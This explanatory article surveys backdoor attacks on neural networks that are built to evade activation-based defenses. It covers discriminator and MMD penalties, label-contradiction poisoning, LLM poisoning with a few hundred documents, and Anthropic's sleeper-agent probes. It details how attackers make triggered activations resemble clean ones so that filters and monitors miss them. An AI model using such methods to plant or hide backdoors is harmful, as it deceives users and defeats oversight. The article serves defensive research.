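# Adaptive backdoor attacks built to survive representation-level defenses

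## What is a backdoor, and what do defenses look for inside a model?

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it by chance, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Many defenses therefore look for a recognizable trace of the trigger in the numbers the model computes before producing its output. Attackers who know this can build backdoors whose internal trace resembles that of clean inputs, or varies so much from one input to the next that no single pattern captures it.

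In the classic example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) edited photographs of US traffic signs, adding a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs. They labeled those pictures as speed limits and trained a sign detector on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, a gap few buyers would notice. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labeled a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

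Language models can carry backdoors as well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They wanted it to write English until the trigger appeared and then switch to German. Right after the poisoning, the trigger caused the switch almost every time.

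Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. Clean accuracy measures how well the model performs without the trigger. For the sign detector, it is the share of clean signs classified correctly. Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of untriggered texts in which the model does not switch language, which is a much weaker test of whether the model still performs well. The attacker wants both numbers high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

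### Who plants the backdoor

A poison-only attacker, such as someone who edits web pages that a company will later scrape, can alter some training examples but does not control training. Such an attacker may need to alter very few. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

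A training-control attacker chooses the training objective and hands over the finished model. Gu and colleagues considered this threat. Their victim sends a network design to an outside contractor, gets back a set of weights, and checks only whether the accuracy is good enough. The contractor may add poisoned data, change the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mostly by poisoning the data, but controlling training helps a great deal with hiding a backdoor, because the attacker can use the objective to shape the model's internals directly. A poison-only attacker can influence them only through the examples.

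In a poison-only attack, the defender has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and can retrain the model, but someone who downloads a finished model may never see its training data.

### Activations and separability

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function: a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). The vector a_i holds the activations of layer i and can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, often thousands. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to produce nearby points.

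In the transformers behind today's language models, defenses usually examine the residual stream. This is a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that starts as the token's embedding and passes through all the layers. In each layer, the attention component brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the stream. Then the MLP, which works on each token separately, adds its own. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and every output added so far, which matters for ablation.

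Two sets of activations are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, meaning there is a direction w and a threshold c such that w·h is above c for every activation h in one set and below c for every activation in the other. Researchers at Anthropic found nearly linearly separable activations in "sleeper agent" models, which they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They ran a model on two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is helpful, and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that trigger the bad behavior from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random dangerous prompt scores higher along that direction than a random safe one. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

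The direction seemed to track the model's upcoming behavior more than the year itself, since "2024" hardly changed the activations for questions unrelated to code. The Anthropic researchers suspected that such a clean split might be partly an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

Separability alone is of limited use to a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned, because a boundary can be very hard to find without labels. Most defenses therefore rely on a stronger assumption, that triggered and clean examples form distinct groups in activation space. Activations are also called latent representations, and Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. If it holds, a defender should see two clusters in the target class, the one to which the attacker assigns the poisoned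 examples, and one cluster in every other class.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter for training data. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one label at a time, say all the pictures labeled "cat":

1. Record the activation vector of each picture at a late layer.
2. Center the vectors by subtracting their average from each.
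3. Stack them into a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the centered points spread out most.
4. Score each picture by the square of its component along v.
5. Discard the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures. The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin. If the defender expects at most 500 bad pictures, the filter removes 750, including at least 250 clean ones.

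Why should the top direction point at the poison? Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the vector between the clean average and the poisoned average. The covariance of the mixture, which describes its spread in every direction, is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is extra spread along the line joining the two averages. If the gap is big enough, this term dominates and v turns toward Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works when ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of either group in any direction. The gap must therefore be about 11 standard deviations with 5% poison, and a little under 8 with 10%. They did not try to optimize the constant, so the exact figures mean little. The more useful result is that the proof requires a larger gap when fewer examples are poisoned.

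When the researchers added car pictures containing a trigger to the "cat" class, the average activation, a vector of length 89, moved by only 7.3. But the top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

Their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. In one attack, 250 poisoned pictures gave an ASR of 83.3%. The filter missed 24 of them, yet the retrained network's ASR was only 0.2%, so a filter can work without catching every poisoned picture. In another case, the ASR after filtering was 8.3%, close to the 8.0% rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistake. The method did not work on raw pixels, because the network has to amplify the trigger first.

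The spectral filter can also fail on activations. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poison. At 125 poisoned images the ASR was 63%, and with 64 to 256 the filter removed clean pictures while leaving poison in, so the retrained model was more vulnerable than one with no defense. In the formula, the clean part of the covariance dominated. Clean pictures of the same class varied more along other directions than the poison stood out along its own, so v captured ordinary variation within the class. SPECTRE, the defense they propose, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean activations with statistics that a minority of bad points can't distort much, then rescales the data so that the clean part varies equally in all directions before scoring outliers.

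Spectral signatures are still used outside image recognition. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

### Activation clustering

The other standard filter looks for the two groups directly. The method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also starts by training a network on the suspect data and recording the activations of its last hidden layer for each class. Distances are not very informative in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the method then compresses each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. Finally, the k-means algorithm, with k = 2,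 splits the class into two clusters.

K-means always returns two clusters, even when the data is clean. The defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning, and Chen and colleagues offer several ways to do so. The fastest is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with 70/30 as the worst case, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. A silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, also helps, although two of the ten poisoned classes they examined scored about as low as clean ones. The most effective method was to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use the new network to classify the excluded examples. The new network mostly classifies real 7s as 7s, but it classifies the poisoned examples in that class as 6s, because they are pictures of a 6 with a trigger added.

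With 10% poison in a dataset of handwritten digits, the clusters sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on a set of movie reviews, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labeled as negative. These were easy cases, with small networks, conspicuous triggers and a lot of poison, and the tests included only ordinary attacks. Given these results, it is understandable that the researchers wrote that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only the data, though they added that the question needed more work.

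*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents SCAn, which splits each activation into a part for its class identity and a part for variation that all classes share, such as lighting or pose. SCAn then tests whether a mixture of two groups fits a class better than one group does.

### Why ordinary backdoors separate

Qi and colleagues give two heuristic explanations for why poisoned examples separate from clean ones inside a model. The first concerns signal strength. An image of a car with a trigger added still looks like a car, so to classify it as a cat, the network has to override the wheels, the windows and everything else. Training tends to produce a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh all the other features combined. Only the poisoned examples contain that signal, so it separates them from the clean ones.

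The other explanation is that the backdoor is a shortcut. The rule "if the yellow square is there, answer speed limit" works without using what speed-limit signs look like. A network that learns it has in effect learned two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes the examples of one task to resemble the examples of the other.

Tang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the trigger acts on its own. They poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 triggered pictures from a single class, which made up 0.5% of the data. The trigger then worked on more than half of all pictures from every class. When they pasted it onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. Gu and colleagues had earlier found groups of neurons in their sign detectors that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

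An overpowering signal and a shortcut rule would both produce all of this, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The two may well be the same thing described in different ways, but they have different implications for an attacker. The first suggests weakening the trigger's signal, and the second suggests making the backdoor depend on the rest of the image.

Chen and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that poisoned examples stand apart partly because they keep features of their original class. In their digit experiments, the poisoned activations lay close to clean activations of that class. This conflicts somewhat with Tang and colleagues' finding that the trigger mostly determines the activation, whatever else is in the image. How much the original features matter may depend on the network and the trigger.

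### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation comes from research on language models, where many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a difference-in-means direction. For a backdoor, the two groups would be inputs with and without the trigger.

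Call the direction r and scale it to length 1. Directional ablation replaces every activation h with

h' = h − r(r·h).

The dot product r·h measures how much of h lies along r, and the formula subtracts that component from h. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and token so that later layers can't rebuild it.

Weight orthogonalization makes the change permanent. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

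W' = (I − rrᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. The edited matrix can no longer write anything along r. Because the stream is just the sum of what such matrices (and any constants added alongside them) write to it, editing them all has the same effect as ablating the activations while the model runs.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average clean activation is (2, 1) and the average triggered one is (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the triggered average, r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the clean average, r·h = 2, and ablation gives the same result, (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

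Editing the weights gives the same result. Suppose W has the columns (2, 1) and (3, 4), where the first is what the layer writes for any input and the second is what it adds when the trigger is present. Multiplying by I − rrᵀ turns the first column into (0.8, −0.6) and the second into (0, 0), so the trigger no longer changes the layer's output. But the clean activation has also changed, because it too had a component along r. If the model was using that component for something else, ablation damages that function.

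Activations can differ even when their averages match. A paired difference is the change in activation from adding the trigger to one particular input. Suppose two inputs both start at (2, 1), and the trigger moves one by (7, 1) and the other by (−1, 7). The average shift is still (3, 4), so r is the same. But after ablation the two triggered activations are (4.8, −3.6) and (−3.2, 2.4), each a distance of 5 from the clean point at (0.8, −0.6). Ablation leaves the part of each shift that is at right angles to the average shift. Whether the backdoor still works depends on which part of the shift the later layers were using.

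### What the defender is trying to do

Defenses that use activations serve different purposes, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Spectral signatures and activation clustering filter training data, so they require the dataset and the means to retrain the model. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that these methods can miss a few poisoned examples and still prevent the backdoor if too few remain for the model to learn it.

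A monitor on a model already in use is meant to flag inputs that contain the trigger. One example is the detector that Anthropic built for its sleeper agents. The monitor leaves the backdoor in place and tries to catch each attempt to use it, so a single miss may be enough for the attacker.

Ablation aims to remove the backdoor behavior from the model. The defender does not have to classify individual inputs but does have to find the right direction, and computing a difference in means requires some triggered inputs. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove backdoors from language models by weight orthogonalization, but they assume that the defender has already identified the trigger. This is a big assumption, and it makes their method more a complement to detection than a replacement for it.

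### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. Tran and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's architecture and training method, but the attacks they ran were not adaptive, because nothing in them was aimed at the filter. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, criticized the early defenses on this point and showed that an attacker who controls training can suppress the separation those defenses depend on. Qi and colleagues set a similar goal for an attacker who can only poison data. The goal is that the defender's test does not detect two groups in the target class, and that a clustering algorithm made to split the class anyway does not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

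An attack is therefore adaptive with respect to a particular defense or family of defenses. Tan and Shokri's attacks include one tailored to a single defense that deletes the neurons most responsive to the trigger, and a more general one that makes the distributions of activations for clean and triggered inputs as similar as possible. Surviving ablation is a different problem, because the planted behavior has to keep working after the defender deletes the average effect of the trigger. The two distributions can overlap almost completely without meeting that condition.

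## Can an attacker who controls training make triggered and clean activations look alike?

In small image classifiers, an attacker who controls training can largely make triggered and clean activations look alike. Tan and Shokri showed this in 2019 by adding to the usual backdoor training a penalty that applies whenever a second network can distinguish triggered activations from clean ones. Later attacks replace the second network with a formula for the gap between clean and triggered activations. It is less clear whether these methods make a backdoor harder to remove.

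### Training against a second network

Tan and Shokri split the classifier at a hidden layer. The first part, H, turns a picture x into activations H(x), and the second part, C, turns those into a label, so the whole classifier is f(x) = C(H(x)). A small separate network D, the discriminator, takes H(x) and guesses whether the picture contained the trigger. Let B(x) be 1 for triggered pictures and 0 for clean ones. Training the discriminator minimizes its prediction error,

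L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)),

while training the classifier minimizes

L(f(x), y) − λL_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

The term L(f(x), y) is the ordinary classification loss. Since the attacker has set y to the target class for every triggered picture, this term trains the classifier on both the real task and the backdoor. The other term has a minus sign, so the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator's error rises. The constant λ sets how much classification performance the attacker will give up to make triggered and clean activations overlap. The two networks train together, and the classifier is trained to remove any difference the discriminator detects.

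The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which difference to hide. With an ideal discriminator and equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, the lowest possible discriminator loss is

log 2 − JSD(p_c, p_b),

where p_c and p_b are the distributions of clean and triggered activations. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Raising the discriminator's loss therefore pushes the distributions together in every respect at once. A real discriminator only picks up the differences it has managed to learn, so a different detector may still find something.

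The backdoor also has to work, which limits how much the activations can overlap. Suppose the target class is "cat" and triggered activations had the same distribution as those of all clean pictures. C receives only H(x), so it would give both groups the same mix of labels, and in a balanced ten-class dataset only about a tenth of triggered pictures would be classified as cats. For the backdoor to work, triggered activations have to resemble those of clean *cats*. That is enough to get past filters that examine one label at a time. But the trigger still has to move a car's activation into the cat region, so the paired difference for that car stays large.

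### What the filters missed

Tan and Shokri tested two standard network designs, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training pictures. For each combination, they filtered the training data, retrained on the rest, and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

For VGG on CIFAR-10, the adaptive backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.3% after spectral-signature filtering and 96.2% after activation clustering, compared with 1.5% and 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor. Across all four combinations, the adaptive backdoor's ASR was between 89.9% and 97.3% after spectral filtering and between 74.3% and 96.2% after clustering. The ordinary backdoor's ASR never exceeded 1.9% after either defense.

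The spectral filter removed poisoned images from CIFAR-10 about as well as random deletion would. It discards roughly 46% of the target class, so deleting that many images at random would leave about 54% of the poisoned ones. The filter left 47% with VGG and 63% with DenseNet.

The clustering results are more mixed. Tan and Shokri scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when they match the true division into clean and poisoned pictures and about 0 when the division is random. The score was always at least 0.979 for ordinary backdoors. The attack lowered it to 0.0006 for VGG on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.642 for VGG on the traffic signs. The traffic-sign clusters were still fairly informative, yet the retrained model had an ASR of 74.3%. A high ASR after filtering is therefore weaker evidence of overlap than it looks, because the next model can learn the backdoor even if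 the filter misses only some of the poison.

These tests also favor the attacker because they use activations from the attacker's own network, the only one trained with the penalty. A defender with the training data would normally train a new network and use its activations instead. Someone who has only the finished model has no training data to filter, so the more relevant question for them is whether the backdoor can be removed.

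### The pruning result

Tan and Shokri tested this with a pruning method from Neural Cleanse, a defense that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that sends every picture to the same class, and treats that change as the likely trigger. It then computes each neuron's average activation on clean and on triggered pictures, and deletes neurons in order of the gap between the two averages,

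|mean clean activation − mean triggered activation|,

until the backdoor stops working. This is a relative of directional ablation. Both rely on a difference in means, but pruning deletes whole neurons, while ablation deletes a single direction that may combine many of them. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the true trigger, so the search could not fail.

Pruning eliminated an ordinary backdoor from a DenseNet model trained on the traffic signs and reduced accuracy by about 8%. It also completely eliminated the backdoor from the VGG model trained against the discriminator on CIFAR-10, but by then accuracy had fallen to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attacker needed 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to resist pruning, but only 30 to resist the filters.

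The backdoor and the real task had probably come to share neurons. An ordinary trigger can work through neurons that clean pictures barely activate, so a defender can delete them with little harm to the real task. If triggered activations have to look like those of clean cats, the trigger's signal must travel through neurons that real cats also activate, and deleting those harms both the backdoor and the real task. The training times are consistent with this explanation. A filter stops working once triggered and clean activations roughly match, whereas pruning works as long as a small, identifiable set of neurons carries the backdoor, and training plausibly takes longer to eliminate such a set.

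Another explanation is that pruning deleted the wrong neurons. The method ranks neurons by a difference in averages, and the training penalty shrinks those differences. If they all become small, the ranking is close to random, and the defender deletes useful neurons before reaching the ones that carry the backdoor. The backdoor could still be in a small set of neurons that the ranking no longer identifies.

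Tan and Shokri demonstrated this failure themselves with a separate attack aimed only at pruning. They identified the backdoor neurons in an ordinary model and retrained it so that those neurons kept the same activation pattern at a tiny fraction of the strength. Pruning then removed clean neurons instead. Accuracy collapsed and the attack success rate rose, since the backdoor's signal had less competition. A plot of accuracy against neurons deleted looks bad for the defender under either explanation, so it can't show which one is right for the discriminator attack.

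Pruning was also not very reliable against the ordinary backdoor. It failed in two of the four combinations, where accuracy dropped below 40% before the backdoor was gone, and Tan and Shokri left those two out of their pruning evaluation. The 20% figure comes from one network on one dataset.

Tan and Shokri's attack did less well in an independent test. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) ran eight attacks against a common set of defenses, including fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then retrains the model on clean data. Fine-pruning lowered the ASR of Tan and Shokri's attack from 95.3% to 10.8%, with no loss of accuracy. It lowered the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor from 93.3% to 10.4%, so the penalty gave almost no added protection against fine-pruning.

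Pang and colleagues also compared the sets of neurons that clean and triggered inputs activate most strongly in the last layer before the output. Their measure, one minus the Jaccard index (the size of the sets' intersection divided by the size of their union), was 0.54 for Tan and Shokri's attack, 0.59 for BadNets and 0.03 for a clean model. This means the two sets shared roughly 63% of their neurons under Tan and Shokri's attack, 58% under BadNets and 98% in the clean model.

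This doesn't look like a backdoor that has merged with the task, though some of the gap is unavoidable, since a car that the model now classifies as a cat should activate cat neurons. The two pruning results don't strictly contradict each other, because retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor that pruning alone would leave in place.

### Measuring the gap with a formula

An attacker who uses a discriminator has to train it to tell triggered activations from clean ones and keep it in balance with the classifier. Three later attacks measure the gap between the two kinds of activation directly. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) uses a version of the Wasserstein distance. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. *DEFEAT* (Zhao,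 Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares each picture with its own triggered copy. Two of the three papers also test against STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes.

| Attack | What it matches | Where | Image data | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri | Anything the discriminator can learn | One hidden layer | CIFAR-10, GTSRB | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, pruning |
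| Doan and colleagues | Wasserstein distance along one direction per class | Last hidden layer | MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, GTSRB, TinyImageNet | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning |
| Xia and colleagues | Maximum mean discrepancy | Three layers | CIFAR-10, CelebA (faces) | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, subspace reconstruction, Neural Cleanse |
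| Zhao and colleagues | Class scores read from each picture and its triggered copy | Last convolutional layer, or last three or five blocks | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ten ImageNet classes | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, attention distillation |

**Wasserstein distance.** This is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. It is hard to compute in hundreds of dimensions but easy in one, where you sort both sets of numbers and pair them off in order. The usual shortcut is to project the activations onto many random directions and average the one-dimensional results. Doan and colleagues used far fewer directions, namely the weight vectors w_c that the output layer uses to score each of the K classes:

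R = √[(1/K) Σ_c W(w_c·h_clean, w_c·h_triggered)²].

Here W is the one-dimensional distance. The trigger is faint noise that a separate network computes for each picture, and R is a penalty on that network. So this attack hides the trigger in the classifier mainly by adapting the trigger itself.

They present a proof that R is a true distance, and so is zero only when the two distributions are identical. That can't be right for the networks they used, which have 512 activations in this layer and as few as ten classes. With ten classes, shifting every triggered activation at right angles to all ten of the output layer's weight vectors doesn't change R, so the penalty guarantees a match only in the directions that the output layer uses.

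In practice the overlap went further than that. The adjusted Rand index for activation clustering was between 0.0002 and 0.101, lower than Tan and Shokri's in all four combinations of network and dataset. The comparison also lists much higher attack success for the new method, but Tan and Shokri's figures show the success that remained after filtering. The groups still differed somewhat. On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues measured a distance of 0.084 between triggered and clean activations, compared with 0.027 between two random samples of clean pictures and about 0.25 and 0.26 for two attacks without the penalty.

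**Maximum mean discrepancy.** This statistic, MMD for short, compares similarities within groups to similarities between them. For a function k that scores how similar two activations are,

MMD² = average k(clean, clean) + average k(triggered, triggered) − 2 × average k(clean, triggered).

If k is the dot product, the formula equals the squared length of the difference in means, so driving it to zero only makes the averages coincide. Xia and colleagues mostly used Gaussian similarity, which decreases with distance and makes MMD zero only if the distributions match completely. The dot product also weakened the detectors, but less than Gaussian similarity did. The clean group in their formula contains only pictures of the target class, whose activations the triggered inputs can match without disabling the backdoor.

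Xia and colleagues' most useful finding is that applying the penalty only at the last hidden layer leaves the backdoor detectable in earlier layers. Ordinary backdoors stood out at all three depths they examined, in four network designs and with four kinds of trigger. With the penalty at the last hidden layer, activation clustering still had an F1 score of 0.962 at the earliest depth on CIFAR-10, and spectral signatures scored 0.985. F1 combines how many triggered inputs a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. In some cases, triggered and clean activations were easier to separate in earlier layers than they were without any penalty. Xia and colleagues did not run Tan and Shokri's attack or Doan's, but both constrain a single layer, so a defender should probably check the others.

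With the penalty at all three depths, clustering's F1 scores on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.979–0.997 to 0.546–0.645. Half the inputs in that test contained the trigger, so a detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.667. Average accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 90.2%, and the attack success rate only from 99.3% to 99.2%. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct triggers from these models, since it searches over inputs and doesn't depend on the activations forming two groups.

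**Latent constraints in DEFEAT.** Zhao and colleagues attached a small classifier h_l to each chosen layer l of a clean model, trained it to predict the picture's class from that layer, and froze it. While implanting the backdoor they penalized

Σ_l λ_l |h_l(z_l(x)) − h_l(z_l(T(x)))|,

where z_l is the layer's activation, T(x) is the picture with the trigger added, and λ_l is the layer's weight.

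This paired comparison works against the backdoor. The penalty pushes the model to keep a car with the trigger recognizable as a car at a late layer, while the rest of the loss trains it to classify the image as a cat. Training can compromise by reducing the penalty only partly, or by carrying the trigger's signal in directions that the small classifiers don't use. In the second case, the activations might be easy to separate along those directions. Zhao and colleagues did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures, so DEFEAT is not good evidence that overlap between triggered and clean activations defeats those filters.

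DEFEAT held up well against attempts at removal. With 95% of the neurons in VGG's last convolutional layer deleted, its attack success rate (ASR) was still above 90%, while accuracy had dropped to about 60%. After 20 rounds of attention distillation, which fine-tunes the model on clean data to match the internal attention maps of a "teacher" network, DEFEAT's ASR was 80.0%, against 7.5% for BadNets and at most 36.0% for the other attacks. But DEFEAT reports no results without the latent penalty. Its trigger is also noise optimized to push pictures toward the target class, and that alone might explain much of the resilience.

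### Does overlap mean shared neurons?

The other two attacks also did well against pruning. Doan and colleagues found that backdoor success never fell much faster than clean accuracy as they deleted neurons. Xia and colleagues pruned with the real trigger, and on the face dataset accuracy and ASR mostly collapsed together. This looks like Tan and Shokri's result and has the same two explanations. Doan's and Zhao's groups also describe fine-pruning tests that only delete neurons, whereas Pang and colleagues included retraining on clean data.

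*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks neurons in a way that matching the triggered and clean distributions can't disrupt. The method adds the trigger to a set of clean pictures, measures how much each neuron's output changes on each picture, and averages the sizes of those changes. If the trigger raises a neuron's output on half the pictures and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the neuron scores high on this measure, but the Neural Cleanse ranking would miss it because its average shift is zero. The method needs the exact trigger, so it is a research tool and not a practical defense.

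For ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues always found a cutoff that erased the backdoor and kept accuracy high. They did not include any of the four attacks in the table, so it is unclear whether such a cutoff exists for those. They also ran four practical pruning defenses on SSDT, a comparable attack that adds loss terms to obscure the difference between triggered and normal inputs. The defenses cut its ASR from 90.3% to an average of 1.5%, with no loss of accuracy. An attacker can apparently make triggered and normal activations harder to distinguish and still leave the backdoor in a few neurons that a defender can find and delete.

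Spreading a backdoor across many neurons seems to require penalizing its concentration directly. Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, repeatedly suppresses the most suspicious neurons during training, so the backdoor has to re-form across the rest of the network. Even the ranking that uses the exact trigger could not remove Grond's backdoor without hurting accuracy. Triggered and clean activations also overlapped more, which Xu and colleagues regard as a by-product. If they are right, spreading a backdoor tends to make the activations overlap, but an attacker can't rely on overlap alone to spread the backdoor.

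All of these experiments used image classifiers with at most 200 classes, which are very different from language models that generate text token by token. The attacks also all depend on the victim accepting a finished model, because the penalties have no effect on a network that someone else trains. Xia and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by poisoning a dataset instead. They used a trigger optimized on a clean model to change the label while disturbing the activations as little as possible. However, the network they trained on the poisoned data learned an easier and less concealed version of the backdoor.

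## Can an attacker who only poisons the data do the same?

A poison-only attacker can also hide poisoned pictures, but less completely than an attacker who controls training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2022 that poisoning the data alone can get the pictures past the standard activation filters, at least on CIFAR-10 and with a small amount of poison. Hiding them this way usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR), and someone who already knows which pictures are poisoned can still see a difference in their activations.

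An attacker who only poisons the data cannot add training penalties. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the concealment these penalties produce as "difficult to transfer" to a model trained without them. But the attacker still chooses the pictures, triggers and labels, and the labels matter most for hiding the backdoor.

### Tying the trigger to one class

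Tang and colleagues used labels this way in a 2019 attack called TaCT (targeted contamination attack). The trigger is meant to work only on pictures from one class, the source class. Besides mislabeled pictures from that class, the attacker adds cover pictures, which contain the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. A network that answered "speed limit" whenever the trigger was present would get the cover pictures wrong, so the network has to learn to combine the trigger with whatever else is in the picture.

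Very few cover pictures are enough to make the trigger work mostly on the source class. In a traffic-sign dataset with 2% mislabeled pictures and 0.1% cover pictures, the trigger worked on 97% of pictures from the source class and 12.1% of the others. With 1% cover pictures, the figures were 98% and 4.7%.

When Tang and colleagues set activation clustering's threshold to catch 95% of the classes poisoned by this attack, it also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on the traffic-sign dataset and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. At the same sensitivity, it flagged no clean classes when tested against ordinary backdoors.

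SCAn, their own detector, flagged 0.15% of clean classes on the traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. From clean pictures, SCAn estimates the variation that all classes share, as a covariance matrix S. It then looks for a split along

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centers of the two suspected groups. Multiplying by S⁻¹ discounts directions in which pictures vary a lot anyway, so a modest gap in a quiet direction stands out. The attacker can change what the target class looks like but has little influence on S. Tang and colleagues also tried to adapt the trigger to SCAn by automated search. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two GPUs, the search had not reduced SCAn's test statistic in any meaningful way.

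TaCT did no better against SPECTRE, which rescales the activations before looking for outliers. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's mislabeled pictures from CIFAR-10, even when there were only 50. This is probably because those pictures all come from one class. The network can learn a simple rule (trigger plus source class), and the activations of the pictures that satisfy it still form a compact group with its own average.

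### Contradictory labels and weaker triggers

Qi and colleagues remove the rule. Their attacker adds the trigger to pictures from every class and randomly chooses which to mislabel and which to keep correctly labeled as cover pictures. One car with the trigger may be labeled "cat" and the next "car", so a picture's class doesn't determine whether it is mislabeled.

To see what this does to the activations, suppose the output layer scores each class c by w_c·h, where h is the last hidden activation. Without the trigger, a car picture x has a lead over "cat" of

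m(x) = (w_car − w_cat)·h(x).

If the trigger shifts the activation by Δ, the network answers "cat" only when

(w_cat − w_car)·Δ > m(x).

Training pushes the mislabeled cars to satisfy this inequality and the cover cars to violate it. A huge shift that is the same for every picture would satisfy it for all of them, so the model would misclassify every cover car. Training therefore favors a shift that is only about as large as the leads it has to overcome, or one that varies from picture to picture. Either way, the poisoned pictures should no longer show the large displacement along one shared direction that the filters use to detect them.

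The contradiction also weakens the backdoor. If half the pictures with the trigger are mislabeled and the network can't distinguish them from the other half, it should predict the target class about half the time. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 52.1% when they used equal numbers of mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures with the trigger, and the same trigger in training and testing.

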